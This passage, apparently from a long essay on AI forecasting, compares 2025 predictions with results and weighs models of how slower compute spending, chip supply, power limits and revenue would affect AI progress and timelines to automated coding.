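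*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that future models would follow the faster recent trend instead of the long-run one. The prediction was right, but making it didn't require a theory of why progress had sped up.

In a larger test, 421 survey respondents predicted AI results for the end of 2025. Most worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

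| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

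The benchmark forecasts were generally good. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year's benchmark scores therefore provided little evidence about which group's view of AI was right. The revenue forecast was the least accurate, and an outdated starting figure explains only part of the error.

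Forecasting panels that were less enthusiastic about AI predicted benchmark results less accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) both underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY benchmarks.

### Forecasts that followed from an explanation

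*AI 2027* predicted that a feedback loop in AI research would lead to superintelligence in late 2027. AI Futures Project's own review of the predictions for 2025, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August 2026, the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure.

These grades depend on how one combines very different predictions. The authors expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast, and compute grew mostly on schedule. METR's 80% time horizon was growing 4% faster than a central path from the authors' model, but only 66% as fast as the path on their published chart, which contained an error.

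The most direct test of the explanation is the forecast in *AI 2027* that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In both reviews, the authors judged that this speedup was behind schedule. However, METR's later findings at Anthropic led Cotra to estimate that software progress there was two to three times as fast as before. If she is right, the speedup, which is the scenario's central mechanism, arrived on time or early, even though most of the scenario's other numbers are running late.

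In an earlier forecast, from 2020, Cotra used the spending explanation to estimate when developers would be able to afford enough compute to train a transformative AI system, with the human brain as a guide to how much they would need. In a retrospective that a reader quotes under the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the writer Scott Alexander concludes that she was close on both developers' willingness to spend and the price of computation. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and Alexander puts the actual rate at 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at her rate and 243-fold at his, so she underestimated software progress by a factor of about 65. Her low figure came mainly from the AlexNet study, which measured progress on an easy target and so missed most of the improvement at the frontier.

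Sceptics twice announced that scaling had hit a wall. In March 2022, Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, arguing that falling prediction error did not amount to genuine comprehension. GPT-4 came out a year later. Comprehension is hard to measure, so almost no benchmark result could refute his argument, but the title was badly wrong if read as a forecast about useful work.

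In November 2024, press reports said that larger training runs at leading companies were producing disappointing gains, which renewed claims that AI progress had hit a wall. The reports were partly right about training runs. Early in 2026, the *AI 2027* team guessed that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year before. But GPT-4.5 had performed about as well as scaling trends implied, and progress was already accelerating through reasoning models. The reports therefore supported only the narrow claim that bigger initial training runs were no longer the best use of money, though many readers concluded that AI progress as a whole was stalling.

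Two sceptical forecasts are still open. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that horizon growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because of the limits of reinforcement learning, but growth hasn't slowed so far. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's findings at Anthropic count against this prediction, unless "meaningfully" means without human help.

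### What slower spending would do

The different explanations imply very different slowdowns. Suppose that training budgets stop growing, so that only cheaper chips add to frontier training compute, at about a quarter of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If compute and software have each supplied about half of the recent gains, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would slow as follows:

| Assumption | ECI points per year |
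|---|---|
| Capability has its own momentum | 14 |
| Compute slows, but software progress continues | About 9 |
| Compute slows, and software progress slows in proportion | About 3.5 |

A feedback loop could raise either of the lower figures, perhaps above 14, if AI research more than made up for the missing compute. Much of the disagreement about a slowdown is therefore about whether software progress depends on compute.

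Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that it does. In their model, the time horizon depends on A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the software. Software improves according to a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Software can grow at a steady rate only if growth in experiments offsets this rising difficulty. That happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E, so

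growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises 1%. If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, time horizons grow in proportion to total R&D compute. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of horizons, so a doubling that took seven months would take 14.

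To test part of the model, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes within each family, where training methods barely varied. On logarithmic scales, a straight line with one shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizons, or 95% after they adjusted for how well each developer balanced model size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold. The researchers don't consider this decisive, because they had only two families, estimated many horizons from other benchmarks, and saw some levelling off among the largest models.

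They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute would grow at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A 50% time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay would be seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from seven months to 21, a milestone two doublings away arrives 28 months late, and one four doublings away arrives 56 months late. The delays also grow if returns to compute diminish. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the levelling off in their data, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

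These dates are already too pessimistic. At a seven-month doubling time, GPT-5's three-hour time horizon in August 2025 would have grown to 40 hours in about October 2027, but GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours roughly a year earlier. The proportionality is also in doubt. Epoch AI reports that annual growth in the capacity of newly added AI chips fell from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold since 2024. Frontier training compute kept growing at its usual rate, but time horizons began to double about twice as fast. The ratio changed when developers learned to train reasoning models, and it could change again in either direction.

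The model also can't be used as evidence against a feedback loop, because it assumes there isn't one. Compute is its only input to software research, so AI systems that did all the researchers' work would not speed up progress. Including human researchers as an input changes the result only a little. By the paper's rough calculation, if compute growth halved while staff numbers kept rising 1.6-fold a year, horizon growth would fall by 45% instead of 50%. But AI labour could grow much faster than staff numbers.

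### Slower, but not flat

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, calculates when larger training systems would become too expensive to fund. The computing power of the largest systems was rising 3.55-fold a year, from about 24,000 chips for GPT-4 in 2022 to a planned 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Their cost was rising 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Five of the largest technology companies were on course to invest as much as $770 billion in 2026, combined across all their projects.

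If spending stopped growing, training systems would become more powerful only through better chips, whose performance per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems were due to become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years. Nesov expects capability would keep rising in a straight line, but 3.7 times more slowly.

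Text could run out at about the same time. Mixture-of-experts models save compute but need more training data. Nesov estimates that a very sparse model trained at Abilene would ideally use 400 trillion tokens, while a standard unfiltered collection of web pages contains about 240 trillion. Developers can repeat good text about five times with little loss, which might be enough in 2026. A 2028 system would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, which repetition could hardly supply.

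He also doubted that reinforcement learning could fill the gap, because the public evidence in spring 2025 suggested that it mostly made existing abilities more reliable. This part of his argument has held up worst, since developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since then and the main capability measures have kept rising at least as fast as before.

One reply on the forum argued that he had overstated the slowdown, because factories would keep expanding even if investors lost enthusiasm. If chip production grew 1.3-fold a year and performance grew 1.2-fold, compute would grow 1.56-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Epoch AI's current figure for performance per dollar, 1.49-fold a year, implies 19 years, so the disagreement over hardware is fairly small.

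Another reader thought that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress might not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because companies need time to learn to use the compute they already have. This reader guessed that even if companies immediately stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Steady progress after a brief pause in spending would therefore be poor evidence for momentum.

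### Does invention need frontier compute?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers the best direct evidence on whether software progress would continue if spending slowed. Barnett catalogued 36 inventions used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated from the original papers how much compute the inventors had used. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, roughly one eight-thousandth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

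Nine of the 36 inventions needed almost no computation. Many of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so the inventors didn't have to train a model to prove they worked. But such methods can still require a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a way of spreading a model across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Barnett then considered two hypothetical limits on compute. If regulators had capped each invention's experiments at the compute used to train GPT-2, or each research team's hardware at eight H100s, about half of the inventions would still have been possible. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks the benefits of slower AI progress would probably outweigh the drawbacks, so he had reason to hope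 for a different result.

The finding weakens both the assumption that only compute limits software research and the claim that invention requires a frontier budget. It also makes the middle row of the table above more plausible. If spending slowed, leading developers would still have thousands of times more hardware than most of these inventions needed.

However, Barnett counted inventions without measuring their value. Nearly all of the transformer's advantage appears only in large training runs, so a valuable idea can look ordinary in small experiments. The published figures also leave out failed experiments, earlier research and later tests at full scale, which companies also have to pay for. The catalogue doesn't cover post-training, which produced many recent gains, or the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

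The requirements are also rising. Among inventions that needed substantial computation, the computation grew 2.5-fold a year and the hardware 2.1-fold. If that continues, the typical invention of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. The growth could mean that ideas are getting harder to find, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, or that researchers use more chips because they have them. Barnett suspects that researchers would use chips more sparingly if they were scarce, in which case his estimate overstates the harm a cap would do.

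### What could limit spending

Building computing capacity takes time even when money is available. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would own a cluster worth a trillion dollars by about 2030, but Epoch AI expects the growing lead times to push that back by roughly five years.

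Power and construction already limit the size of single sites. The largest AI data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, and sites of that size take about two years to build. In November 2026, the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens first, the biggest site will have grown only about 2.2-fold a year, so developers who want fivefold growth in training compute will have to combine sites, train for longer or use a larger share of each site.

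The chip industry had a lot of slack when the AI boom began. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, partly because manufacturers could switch existing factories from other chips to AI chips, which they can do only once. One reply to Nesov estimated in 2025 that AI used just 5–10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, and that supplies of memory and chip packaging determined how fast this share could rise. Another reply predicted a shortage of factory capacity around 2028.

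Funding is harder to forecast because it depends on AI's success. AI Futures Project finds that the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, or roughly tenfold a year at the recent pace, but expects growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. The survey's participants, who were unusually optimistic about AI, underestimated revenue by almost half. If revenue keeps exceeding forecasts, Nesov's funding limit will arrive later than he expected. It could also arrive earlier, since companies ordering data centres today are betting on sales two or more years away.

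### What forecasters expect now

Forecasters who emphasise feedback have mostly brought their dates forward during 2026. They often forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed the dates only slightly. If progress continued at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

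These forecasts depend heavily on how much AI already helps. The project's simplest method takes the speed-up in coding, subtracts one, and assumes the remainder keeps doubling until the speed-up reaches a threshold. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a twofold speed-up, a five-month doubling time and a 20-fold threshold. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. METR's findings could change the starting point. Counting from November, Thomas Kwa's estimate that AI makes researchers 2.5 times as fast would still give about spring 2028, while Cotra's tenfold estimate would give spring 2027. Both estimates cover all of a researcher's work, so the speed-up in coding alone is probably larger.

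Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he said he now expected it to be a decent amount faster. His forecasts are still far from the most aggressive. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true.

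Those who emphasise spending mostly expect the slowdown later. Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards, and Nesov's limits start to take effect around 2028. Neither date has arrived, and METR found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year, so the two sides could agree about 2027 and still disagree about 2032.

Broader panels expect much slower change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put the arrival of artificial general intelligence at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The survey set a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Similar panels have underestimated benchmark gains before, but that is a weak reason to dismiss their dates, because benchmark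 gains have also far exceeded gains in the work AI can do unaided.
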